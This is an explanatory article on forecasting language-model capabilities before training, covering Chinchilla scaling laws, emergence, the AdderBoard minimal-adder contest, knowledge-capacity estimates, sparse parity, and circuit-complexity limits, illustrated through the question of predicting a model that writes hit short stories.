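# Predicting when a language model will acquire a new capability before it is trained

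## What has to be predicted: loss, scale and new capabilities

Capability forecasting means predicting, before a language model is trained, what it will be able to do. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a planned model will predict text. Forecasting which new tasks it will be able to perform is much harder, and researchers disagree about how much easier it can become.

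In *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, an essay published in May 2025 on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, Wayne Joubert asked how anyone can predict when a new large language model (LLM) will achieve a new capability. His extreme example was writing a short story that fits the current social mood and becomes a runaway hit, then doing the same every year, from new data, indefinitely and without failure. Repetition makes the task much harder because public mood changes, so a model that had learned only one year's taste would fail the next. Nearly every successful author would fail to meet this standard. Joubert thought nobody could begin to guess how many parameters or what training data such a model would need, since nobody knows an algorithm for the task, but he allowed that some indirect way of predicting it might exist.

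### Training and loss

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a large model has billions of them. Before training, developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless. After each batch of text, backpropagation calculates which direction to change each parameter to make the actual next tokens more probable, and the training program shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. This repeats until the planned supply of tokens runs out. Developers don't enter facts or rules of grammar during this process. In an explainer on emergence, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stresses that, unlike with ordinary software, programmers specify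 how the network learns from data but not how it will produce any particular result.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, when backpropagation computes the corrections. Scale here means a model's size, training data and training compute taken together.

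Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss on that token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Averaging these values over many tokens gives one number for the whole model, and lower is better.

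### The scaling law, with an example

Developers want to know the loss before they spend the money, because it is usually feasible to train the largest models only once. They cannot build ten versions and keep the best. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked around this at the AI company DeepMind by training more than 400 smaller models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They recorded the final loss of each and fitted a formula to the results:

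$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants estimated in the fit. A formula that gives loss as a function of parameters and data is called a scaling law.

The constant E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "she opened the door and saw". The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those exponents, ten times as many parameters shrink the second term by a factor of about 2.2,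 and ten times as many tokens shrink the third by a factor of about 1.9, so each equal improvement in loss requires a larger increase in parameters or tokens than the last.

Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test its conclusions, makes a convenient example. It has 70 billion parameters, over four times as many as the models at the top of the fitted range, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers in gives

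$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in seven. The same calculation gives a predicted loss of 1.81 for a model that does not exist yet, with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training tokens. Training that model would take a hundred times the compute.

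In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, repeated the fit, and found that the published constants match the data poorly. One cause was rounding, especially of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The other was that the original fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The published constants imply that the best ratio for a given compute budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio at which DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

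The corrections change little for Chinchilla itself, where the unrounded original constants give a loss of about 1.92 and the refitted ones about 1.97. They matter more for larger models. The published values predict a loss of 1.81 for the tenfold larger model, while the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues predict 1.89. Their value of E is 1.82, so on their constants no model of any size could reach 1.81.

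Researchers have nonetheless kept using the law. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under a range of perturbations and confirmed its guidance on how to divide compute between parameters and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still quotes the 2022 constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the fitting method as widely used, but notes that the ranges of starting values for the fit are heuristic. An uncertainty of a few hundredths, or somewhat more for a much larger model, is small for a forecast that a developer makes before training starts.

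### From loss to capabilities

The calculation gives a loss of 1.94, but nobody can infer from that number which capabilities the model will have. A capability is a task that a model can perform to a stated standard, such as answering two thirds of a set of exam questions correctly, and the formula has no term for any task.

DeepMind's own comparison of Chinchilla with an older model, Gopher, illustrates how loose the connection is. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which took about the same compute as Chinchilla. The published constants give it a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 worse. Hoffmann and colleagues then ran both models on a large collection of tests:

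| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, high-school exams (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Exam-style questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Mixed set of 62 tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

The gains range from under two points to nearly eleven. The model with the lower predicted loss did worse on some tasks, including college mathematics and formal logic among the 57 exam subjects and dark humour detection among the 62 mixed tasks. Some of these differences may come from other changes, since DeepMind also switched optimisers (the rule for updating parameters) and slightly altered the mix of training text. But a developer who had known both losses in advance still could not have told which tasks would improve a lot and which would get worse.

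The connection between loss and test scores is weaker still across models from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the loss of 18 models from six families on ordinary web text with their scores on six hard tests in mathematics, science and programming. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A developer enlarging one family of models under a fixed training recipe has an easier prediction problem, because lower loss then tends to go with better scores on many tasks.

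Emergent capabilities are the hardest for forecasters to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent capability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By this account, nobody could have predicted such a capability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

### Three different forecasts

Disputes about whether capabilities are predictable often mix up three forecasts that need different evidence.

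A score forecast concerns a task that existing models can already partly do. Suppose three models of increasing size answer 30, 40 and 50 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and the forecaster wants to know what percentage a planned, larger model will get right. The forecaster has to choose a curve that fits these scores and extend it to the larger model. Patel and colleagues write that such fits do well when test results are plentiful and the models score above chance. But they also cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of the fitted curves for individual tasks extrapolate reliably.

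A threshold forecast estimates the scale at which a capability that existing models lack will appear. The forecaster has much less evidence here, because the small models all score zero or no better than guessing, and those flat scores don't show where improvement will begin. Joubert's question about the short story calls for this kind of forecast.

The size at which a capability appears may also vary between training runs. Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared models of equal size that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of a training run. On many tasks, some of the models succeeded reliably and the others failed entirely, and the share that succeeded grew with model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on this result. If the pattern also holds for larger models, forecasters can at most give a probability of success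 at each scale for such tasks.

A timing forecast predicts when a capability will appear during a training run already under way. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a preprint, reports experiments on 30 very small networks trained on an artificial language with identical settings except for the random seed. All 30 learned to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text, but the earliest did so at step 5,650 of training and the latest at step 7,400. Because every run had the same scale, a scaling law could not have predicted these differences. Howe's forecasts use measurements from within each run and give some advance notice, so they can help someone monitoring a run but not someone deciding whether to start one.

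Developers can attempt score and threshold forecasts before training, but a timing forecast like Howe's has to wait until the run has begun. Readers can easily mistake success with one kind of forecast for success with another. Howe's paper deals with named capabilities in small models, where researchers already know which internal changes come first, and Howe describes forecasting across model sizes as a separate problem. The paper therefore does not answer Joubert, though its title might suggest that it does. Similarly, a curve that correctly predicts next year's exam scores is no evidence about a task on which every current model scores zero.

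### Who needs the forecasts

Developers planning a large training run are the most obvious users of such predictions. They often know their compute budget in advance, because they know how many chips they have and for how long, and they must choose the model's size and the amount of data before seeing any results. The scaling law was made to guide this choice, and it does so by predicting loss. A developer who wants the model for programming or scientific work would rather predict its performance on those tasks.

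The other users of forecasts are people who must prepare for dangerous capabilities: safety teams, regulators, and the organisations that a new kind of attack would hit. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly become able, at a certain scale, to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be harder to handle than the same ability arriving gradually. Testing a model after training is a slow substitute for a forecast. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to develop and carry out trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks (it did not seem to). Testing can also be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because, even with the finished models available, they could not confidently rule out that the models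 would help novices develop weapons.

Safety procedures have therefore begun to include forecasts. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for the safety frameworks that developers write under the European Union's code of practice for AI. The template's risk-assessment process includes a heading for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers, so a developer who fills it in has to estimate when its future models will become more dangerous.

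OpenAI faced a related problem in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Meanwhile, it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Like most threshold forecasts, this approach assumed that small runs can reveal something about a large one.

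## Counting parameters and data when the algorithm is known

For some tasks, people can estimate what a model will need without small trial runs. They write down a known algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for the task, and count the parts a machine needs to carry it out. For a neural network, this count gives a parameter budget, the number of adjustable weights the model would need to perform the task. The data requirement, the amount and kind of training text the model needs to learn the task, is harder to estimate.

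### Adding 1 to a byte

*Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* describes a very simple machine that adds 1 to a whole number stored in one byte. A byte is eight binary digits, or bits, so it can hold the numbers 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 gives 0. The machine is made of logic gates, each of which does one elementary operation. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 only if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

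Adding 1 always flips the lowest bit, which takes one NOT gate. Each higher bit flips only if every bit below it is 1, because only then does a carry reach it. So 0111 (seven) becomes 1000 (eight), while in 0101 (five) the carry stops at the second bit and the result is 0110 (six). Every bit above the lowest needs an XOR gate to do the flipping. From the third bit upwards it also needs an AND gate to work out whether the carry has got that far. For a number of n bits, the standard design therefore uses

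$$1 + (n-1) + (n-2) = 2n-2 \text{ gates}$$

The machine needs 12 gates for 7 bits and 14 gates for 8 bits. The two extra gates increase how many numbers it can handle from 128 to 256. Someone who needs to process whole bytes, for example to manipulate text characters, would have no use for the smaller machine, so a small, regular increase in gates would look to them like a jump to the complete skill at 14 gates.

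How large the jump looks and how many gates the task requires both depend on the scoring. Suppose the 12-gate machine handles the lower seven bits and passes the eighth through unchanged. The eighth bit should flip only at 127 and 255, so the machine gives the right answer for 254 of the 256 bytes, or 99.2%. This design therefore reaches the capability at 12 gates if the standard is 99% correct, but at 14 if no errors are allowed.

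The standard design shows that 14 gates are enough, but it does not rule out 13. Joubert points out that a minimum must exist, because one could in principle test every possible arrangement of gates in order of size. With the three gate types above, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ ways to write down a list of 13 gates, although many of them describe the same machine.

### AdderBoard

A language model has to store its procedure in parameters, not gates. In early 2026 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos opened AdderBoard, a public contest to find how few parameters a transformer needs to add two ten-digit numbers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Its defining part is attention, a step that combines information from different positions in the text.

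An entry must answer at least 99% of 10,000 random additions correctly. It must contain attention and generate the answer one token at a time, as a language model does, feeding each digit back in before producing the next. Entrants may choose the format, such as reversed digits, provided it does not give away the answer. They may not put addition-specific steps in the surrounding program. Papailiopoulos's test for this is whether the same code would run a different task with different weights.

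Parameters used in several places count once. A fixed pattern that tells the network each token's position counts as zero parameters, while a learned one counts in full. Papailiopoulos ranks trained models, which learned their weights from examples by a general-purpose method, separately from hand-coded ones, whose weights the entrant worked out directly.

The contest grew out of an experiment with two coding agents. Papailiopoulos gave Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, the same instruction to train the smallest transformer that could do the task. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other entrants, many of them also working with agents, then reduced the number quickly. These are selected entries from the rankings as they stood in April 2026:

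| Parameters | Weights | Accuracy | Main device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | trained | 100% | two layers, enlarged step by step until it worked |
| 1,644 | trained | 99.04% | each pair of digits treated as one token |
| 311 | trained | 99.999% | large weight tables replaced by products of small ones |
| 62 | trained | 100% | digits placed on an arc, most tables shared |
| 36 | hand-coded | 100% | running total held in a single number |
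| 10 | hand-coded | 100% | one layer, with a single number handling the carry |

Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, described a still smaller trained network, with 57 parameters, that passed all 10,010 problems in the contest's checking program, which uses 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases. The April rankings list only his earlier 67-parameter model. Networks normally learn a table that represents each token by several numbers, and a table with two numbers for each of the ten digits has 20 parameters. Zarechnev instead placed the digits at equal distances along a circle, so three numbers define the whole table: the radius, the starting angle and the spacing. Another ten-parameter table does three jobs. In the code repository, also called *MicroAdder*, he describes the write-up as a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper", but anyone can rerun the check.

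The smallest hand-coded design has 5 parameters and appears in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026), a preprint about an AI research agent. The agent designed the adder in eight minutes, working only from the contest rules, and Ganesan submitted it to AdderBoard. It solved all 10,010 problems for each of three sets of random pairs. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 parameters under a strict count, with a disputed claim of 6.

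The network writes the answer from the lowest digit upwards, and at each position it needs the current pair of digits and whether to add a carry. One part of the attention step averages the current pair. Another compares the sum of the previous pair with the digit just written. If the previous pair was 7 and 8, their sum is 15 and the network wrote either 5 or, with an earlier carry, 6, so the difference is 10 or 9. If the pair was 3 and 4, the network wrote 7 or 8, and the difference is 0 or −1. A difference of 9 or 10 always means a carry, and a difference of 0 or −1 means none. The network doesn't need to store the carry because it can recover it from its own output. The five parameters set the scale of the digits, the strength of the averaged pair, the sharpness of the attention, and the threshold and steepness of the carry decision.

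### Representable and learnable

The gap between 5 and 57 reflects the difference between representing a task and learning it. A task is representable at a given size if some setting of the parameters performs it to the stated standard. It is learnable at that size if a training method can reach such a setting from a random start, using the available examples. Hand-coded entries show what is representable, and trained entries show what is learnable. A forecast of what a trained model will do depends on learnability, which usually requires more parameters.

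One reason is that a neat solution can be very hard to learn by training. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, Alex Litzenberger, who built the 36-parameter model, doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn its solution, because it relies on numbers stored at twice the usual precision and produces output scores so large that training would almost certainly become unstable. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Ziming Liu estimated that a network that replaces attention with a simpler averaging step should in theory need only about ten parameters. But its three averaging weights would have to settle in the proportions 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which he found difficult to achieve by training.

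Multiplication provides a cleaner comparison because the model's size stayed the same. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely under standard training. It reached 99% accuracy after the researchers added one training signal that rewarded it for keeping track of the running sums at each step. The model had enough parameters from the start, so a count based on the failed run would have overstated how many it needed.

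Zarechnev's training runs show something similar about the examples. A carry passes through a digit position only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens once in ten random pairs, so each further step makes a chain of carries ten times rarer. Random practice almost never includes a sum such as 9,999,999,999 + 1. Zarechnev therefore began training with 80% carry-heavy examples and reduced the share to zero on a fixed schedule. All three random seeds then produced a working model at 74 parameters, compared with about one in ten at 75 parameters under the old schedule. Three seeds are few, but the difference is large, and it came almost entirely from the choice and order of the data.

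Every record is also only an upper bound on the number of parameters needed. A working model with 62 parameters proves that 62 are enough, but nothing in the contest proves that a smaller number is too few. Failed attempts are weak evidence. Several entrants independently saw accuracy collapse below roughly 800 parameters, which Papailiopoulos recorded as a "parameter cliff", but trained models have since succeeded with less than a tenth of that number. Zarechnev took 36 to 40 parameters, the best hand-coded results he knew of, as the minimum needed to represent the algorithm, and calculated that training required only 1.43 times as many. Compared with the 5-parameter design, the ratio is more than 11.

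Findings at one model size also did not transfer reliably to another. Zarechnev found that sharing one set of scaling weights across the network ruined the model at 170 parameters but worked at 74, and that a simplified attention output failed only at the larger size. He concluded that he could not have planned the route in advance and had to test each assumption again at each size. This was true even for a task that schoolchildren can perform, with a well-known algorithm and a test that takes a couple of minutes.

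The figure also depends on what counts as a parameter. Litzenberger estimates that his model has 95 parameters if every non-zero entry in its tables counts, 36 without the entries that only copy a value from one place to another, and about 12 under some looser conventions. The investment firm Paradigm ran a similar contest, and its *About the Addition Competition* sets a stricter rule that counts frozen weights as well as trained ones. By contrast, in the session after the 5-parameter design, Ganesan's agents "reached one parameter" by writing four of the weights into the program as constants. They disclosed the trick, and a strict count reversed it. As a model gets smaller, more of the algorithm is in the architecture and less in the weights, so a parameter count of 5 is a poor measure of how much information someone had to supply.

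### Counting stored facts

Forecasters can also count the parameters a model needs to store arbitrary facts. Addition has a rule that covers all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a few dozen parameters can replace a table of answers that would take more than 10²¹ bits. Arbitrary facts have no such rule. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so the storage a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts. To convert that storage into a number of parameters, a forecaster only has to know how much one parameter can hold.

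Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, measured how much knowledge a language model can store per parameter. They invented people with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, fields of study and employers, then trained models of many sizes on their biographies. Because they had made up the data, they knew exactly how many bits of information each person contributed, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Across a wide range of sizes, the models could store about 2 bits of retrievable knowledge per parameter.

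Jack Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. For this measurement they used strings of random bits, which contain no pattern, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Morris and colleagues measured how much better than chance a model predicted its training strings, which is somewhat different from Allen-Zhu and Li's test of whether a model could produce a fact on request.

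A forecaster can turn these estimates into a parameter budget. In the invented biographies the number of possible people is the product of the options for each attribute: 2 genders, 12 months, 28 days, 200 years, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers. The information in one biography is the base-2 logarithm of that product:

$$\log_2(2 \times 12 \times 28 \times 200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

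Ten million people therefore amount to about 476 million bits. A model needs about 238 million parameters to learn them all at 2 bits per parameter, or about 132 million at 3.6 bits. A forecaster can thus predict before training, more firmly than for most other capabilities, that a 50-million-parameter model will fail and that a 500-million-parameter model has more than enough capacity.

Even so, capacity alone is not enough. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter by showing the models each biography about a thousand times in different wordings. With about a hundred exposures, the figure fell to roughly 1 bit, and at that rate the same ten million people would require 476 million parameters, twice as many. For facts, a smaller model can therefore make up for its size with more repetition, up to a point. Tasks that have a short exact rule show a similar trade-off between resources.

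### Why the data requirement is not one number

Sparse parity is a standard test problem for this, since everything about it is known except what a particular training run will do. Each example is a string of, say, 100 random bits. Its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in three fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees the strings and labels but is not told which three positions matter.

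Representing the solution is easy. Let s be the number of 1s among the three relevant bits. Then the expression

$$s - 2\max(0,\,s-1) + 2\max(0,\,s-2)$$

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three artificial neurons can compute it. Very few examples contain enough information to find it, too. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so a couple of dozen examples would normally leave only the right one.

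Training by small corrections is much slower, because a partial answer doesn't lower the loss. A network that has found two of the three positions still predicts the label no better than chance. Finding the right positions is therefore more like searching through combinations than improving step by step. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman et al., 2023) proves a lower limit on the resources that gradient-based training needs for this search. It describes four ways to meet the limit: a large network, a large dataset, many training steps, or many random attempts, one of which may succeed by luck.

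Edelman and colleagues found, in both experiments and theory, that wider networks can learn parity from less data. A wider network has more neurons, each with its own random starting weights, so it is more likely to have one that already leans towards the right three positions. Such a neuron needs fewer examples to learn the rest. In the experiments, width helped especially when each neuron started with only a few connections. The number of examples the task requires therefore depends on the network's width and the length of training. A forecaster has to consider a frontier, the set of combinations of width, data and training time where reducing one means increasing another.

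Parity is an extreme case because, unlike most ordinary tasks, it doesn't reward partial answers. But Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and Zarechnev's carry-heavy examples suggest that the same kind of trade-off occurs in less artificial settings. A published figure such as "62 parameters" therefore applies to one recipe and is a poor guide to what a different recipe would need.

### From a dedicated model to a general one

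AdderBoard models only add, but a general language model has to predict every kind of text. Joubert describes its parameters as a budget of bits that training must divide among a very large number of tasks. In his account, the exact algorithm for a task appears when the model is large enough for training to give that task sufficient bits. This is hard to forecast because nobody knows in advance what share of the bits a task will get. The share depends on the mix of text and on how much learning each competing task would lower the loss.

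Learning a new capability can lower a model's total loss by very little. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the training text is a digit in the answer to a long sum. If the model guesses at random among the ten digits, its loss on each of these tokens is 2.3. Learning to add perfectly would reduce that to zero, which would lower the average loss over all text by about 0.000023. The uncertainty in the scaling law for a Chinchilla-sized model is a few hundredths, around a thousand times larger, so a forecast of total loss can't show whether the model will learn to add.

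General models also don't appear to be held back by their parameter count. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (November 2026) reported that Claude Code had written a calculator directly into weights and attached it to small open models whose own weights stayed frozen. Accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers rose from near zero to 100%. The models had hundreds of millions of parameters or more, but general training had not produced a working multiplier in any of them. A forecast that used the attached module's size as the threshold would have predicted the skill far too early.

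General models may also do arithmetic in a way that no textbook algorithm describes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, answer short arithmetic questions. They isolated the circuit, the part of the trained network that does this computation, and then examined its individual neurons. Many of the important ones followed simple partial rules. One neuron might respond whenever the first number lies in a certain range, and another whenever the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number. Each raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer tends to be the one that fits most of the active rules. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy from early in training.

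Other studies give different accounts of how models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation, which is closer to one general procedure. Small models trained only on addition also look more orderly. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) found that a one-layer model handles each digit in its own parallel stream, though it uses different methods for different positions and had high loss on one rare kind of sum. A network may learn a tidy method when addition is its only task and a patchwork of methods when addition competes with other tasks, but these studies don't establish this because they used different models and different sums.

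If a model learns an exact procedure, it can suddenly handle every sum once it has enough parameters, as with the fourteenth gate. With partial rules, a larger model has more rules and gradually gets more sums right, and longer numbers need still more rules. Joubert notes that accuracy would then rise in smaller steps, though the final change from nearly always right to always right might still look abrupt. A forecaster would have to know how many rules a model will need and how many it will learn, and no published method estimates either number before the model is trained.

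Developers can avoid the problem by connecting the model to an ordinary calculator program. The model can then add long numbers once it learns to use the calculator, and its parameters need not contain any arithmetic. But somebody can write the calculator only because the algorithm for addition is known.

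## Why no such count exists for a hit short story

Every estimate in the previous section began with an exact description of what the model had to do, and nobody can write one for a hit short story. Joubert's reasons for pessimism about such a forecast can be spelled out in four steps.

1. A count starts from an exact description of the task, and nobody has one that leads from a moment in public life to the story that will succeed in it.
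2. An upper bound on the size needed comes from building something that works, and nobody has a procedure for building this.
3. A useful lower bound is out of reach too. Even when people have a complete table of a task's inputs and outputs, they know no efficient general method for finding the smallest machine that reproduces it.
4. Nobody can state the data requirement as a number of tokens, because nobody knows which texts teach the skill, and because the mood that the story must fit arises after the training data ends.

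### A task without a specification

A specification states which outputs are correct for every possible input. For the machine that adds 1 to a byte, it is a table with 256 rows. Unlike an algorithm, a specification doesn't have to include a way to find the outputs. For example, we can specify exactly what a program that splits a large number into prime factors should print, and check the result by multiplying, without knowing a fast way to find the factors.

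Writing a hit short story has no clearly specified inputs or outputs. The input would be the state of public life at some moment, but it isn't clear what that includes. It might cover the week's news, what people are posting, and perhaps what they have grown tired of. The output would be any story that would become a hit if published then. If stories are 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish. A specification would have to identify the hits among them for every moment.

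Past hits fill in very little of this table. They show that a particular story succeeded in a particular year, but not which unpublished stories would also have succeeded or whether the same story would succeed again, which depends on how audiences make hits.

### Why a trivial upper bound doesn't help

A hit short story does have an upper bound on the number of parameters needed to produce it, of the kind an AdderBoard entry provides. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so a 1,000-token story takes at most 15,600 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, about 7,800 parameters could store it. If some story of that length would be a hit next year, a tiny network that would print it exists. A network with under a million parameters could hold one hit for each of the next hundred years.

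Nobody can build these networks, because nobody knows which stories to store. The bound is correct but doesn't help a forecaster, who needs to know how large a network must be for training on available text to produce the skill. It shows that storage is a minor part of the problem.

### The smallest machine

Even if somebody supplied the complete table for a task, finding the smallest circuit that reproduces it would mean solving the minimum circuit size problem. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) defines this problem as taking the full list of a function's outputs and finding the smallest number of gates that can compute them. Trying every circuit in order of size soon becomes impossible because the number of circuits grows so fast with size.

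*SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin, 2021) describes a method that turns the question of whether some circuit with a given number of gates reproduces the table into a long logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for a way to make the formula true. This takes seconds for up to 6 gates, can take days for 7 to 12, and is infeasible for 13 or more. The machine that adds 1 to a byte has about 13 gates.

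Proving that no smaller circuit exists is usually much slower than finding one that works. *Cirbo* (Averkov, Belova and colleagues, 2024) includes a test function that outputs 1 when the number of 1s among four bits is divisible by three. The solver found a 7-gate circuit for it in 0.2 seconds, but took almost 20 minutes to show that 6 gates are too few. For a function with ten inputs, whose truth table has only 1,024 rows, it is infeasible in practice to show that 40 gates are too few, according to the paper.

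The smallest known circuit for a function can also be much larger than the smallest possible one. A standard circuit for adding five bits has 12 gates, but 11 are enough. In a 2024 programming contest that reused the 2023 functions, Averkov and colleagues made the best circuits 12% smaller on average, and reduced one that computes remainders from 1,158 gates to 190. Google DeepMind had won the 2023 contest, so the earlier circuits had been carefully designed.

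Theory gives little hope of a much better method. Carmosino and colleagues note that after nearly fifty years nobody knows whether the minimum circuit size problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. But researchers have proved that the version with a partial table, where only some inputs have a stated output, is NP-hard. That version is closer to machine learning, because training examples never cover every input.

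A rough answer can also be hard to get. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits that have only AND and OR gates. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish a list of examples that a formula of size n can reproduce from a list that no circuit of size n² can, where n is the number of input bits. The proof assumes, as most researchers in the field are willing to, that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve.

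These results concern logic gates, but neural networks are closely related to threshold circuits, in which each gate takes a weighted vote of its inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) describe these circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Nobody has yet proved, even for two-layer threshold circuits, that any explicitly described function needs a number of gates that grows faster than every fixed power of the number of inputs.

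### Why an information count fails too

The lower bound for the invented biographies was firm only because Allen-Zhu and Li drew the facts at random, so no pattern could shorten their description. Ordinary text is full of patterns, so to measure how much information it contains, a forecaster would need its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it.

No program can calculate, for every text, the length of the shortest program that prints it. If such a calculator existed, someone could write a second program that goes through all possible texts in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is more than a million characters long. This second program would contain only the calculator and a few extra lines, so it would be much shorter than a million characters. (If the calculator itself is longer than that, a larger number will do.) It would therefore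 print a text that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. Compressing a text gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest program, but no general method can confirm that a shorter program doesn't exist.

This result applies to programs that may run for any length of time, whereas a neural network does a fixed amount of work for each token. With a time limit, one could in principle test every short program, so the minimum length becomes computable, though Goldberg and colleagues explain that the problem has no efficient solution if secure cryptography is possible. The results on circuits also don't rule out a clever proof for one particular task. For example, researchers know that deciding whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd takes exactly 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates when NOT gates are free. But that proof relies on an exact definition of "odd", and there is no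 exact definition of a hit story.

The lower bound is also the least important part of the argument, because even if a forecaster had one, it would only show that smaller models must fail. The addition contest showed that the smallest network anyone has managed to train can be much larger than the smallest possible one.

### Counting examples

For the data requirement, learning theory offers an actual formula. Goldberg and colleagues present a classical theorem about a learner that sees examples with yes-or-no labels and outputs a rule that agrees with all of them. With high probability, the rule will also work on new cases if the number of examples m satisfies

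$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ell \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the number of bits the learner uses to write down its rule, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate on new cases, and δ is the acceptable chance that the learner misses this target. A bad rule is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, and there are few short rules, so a short rule that fits a lot of data is probably a good one. For a 1,000-bit rule, a 1% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, about 69,600 examples are enough.

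Labelling stories as hits or not is easier than writing a hit, but even this task may take a very large number of examples. If one story in 10,000 becomes a hit, a labeller that always answers "no" is right 99.99% of the time, so the tolerated error rate has to be much smaller than the share of hits. At a tolerated error rate of one in 100,000, learning the 1,000-bit rule takes about 70 million labelled stories. The 1,000 bits was only an example, and nobody knows how long a good rule for hit stories is. The number of labelled stories required is almost exactly proportional to that length.

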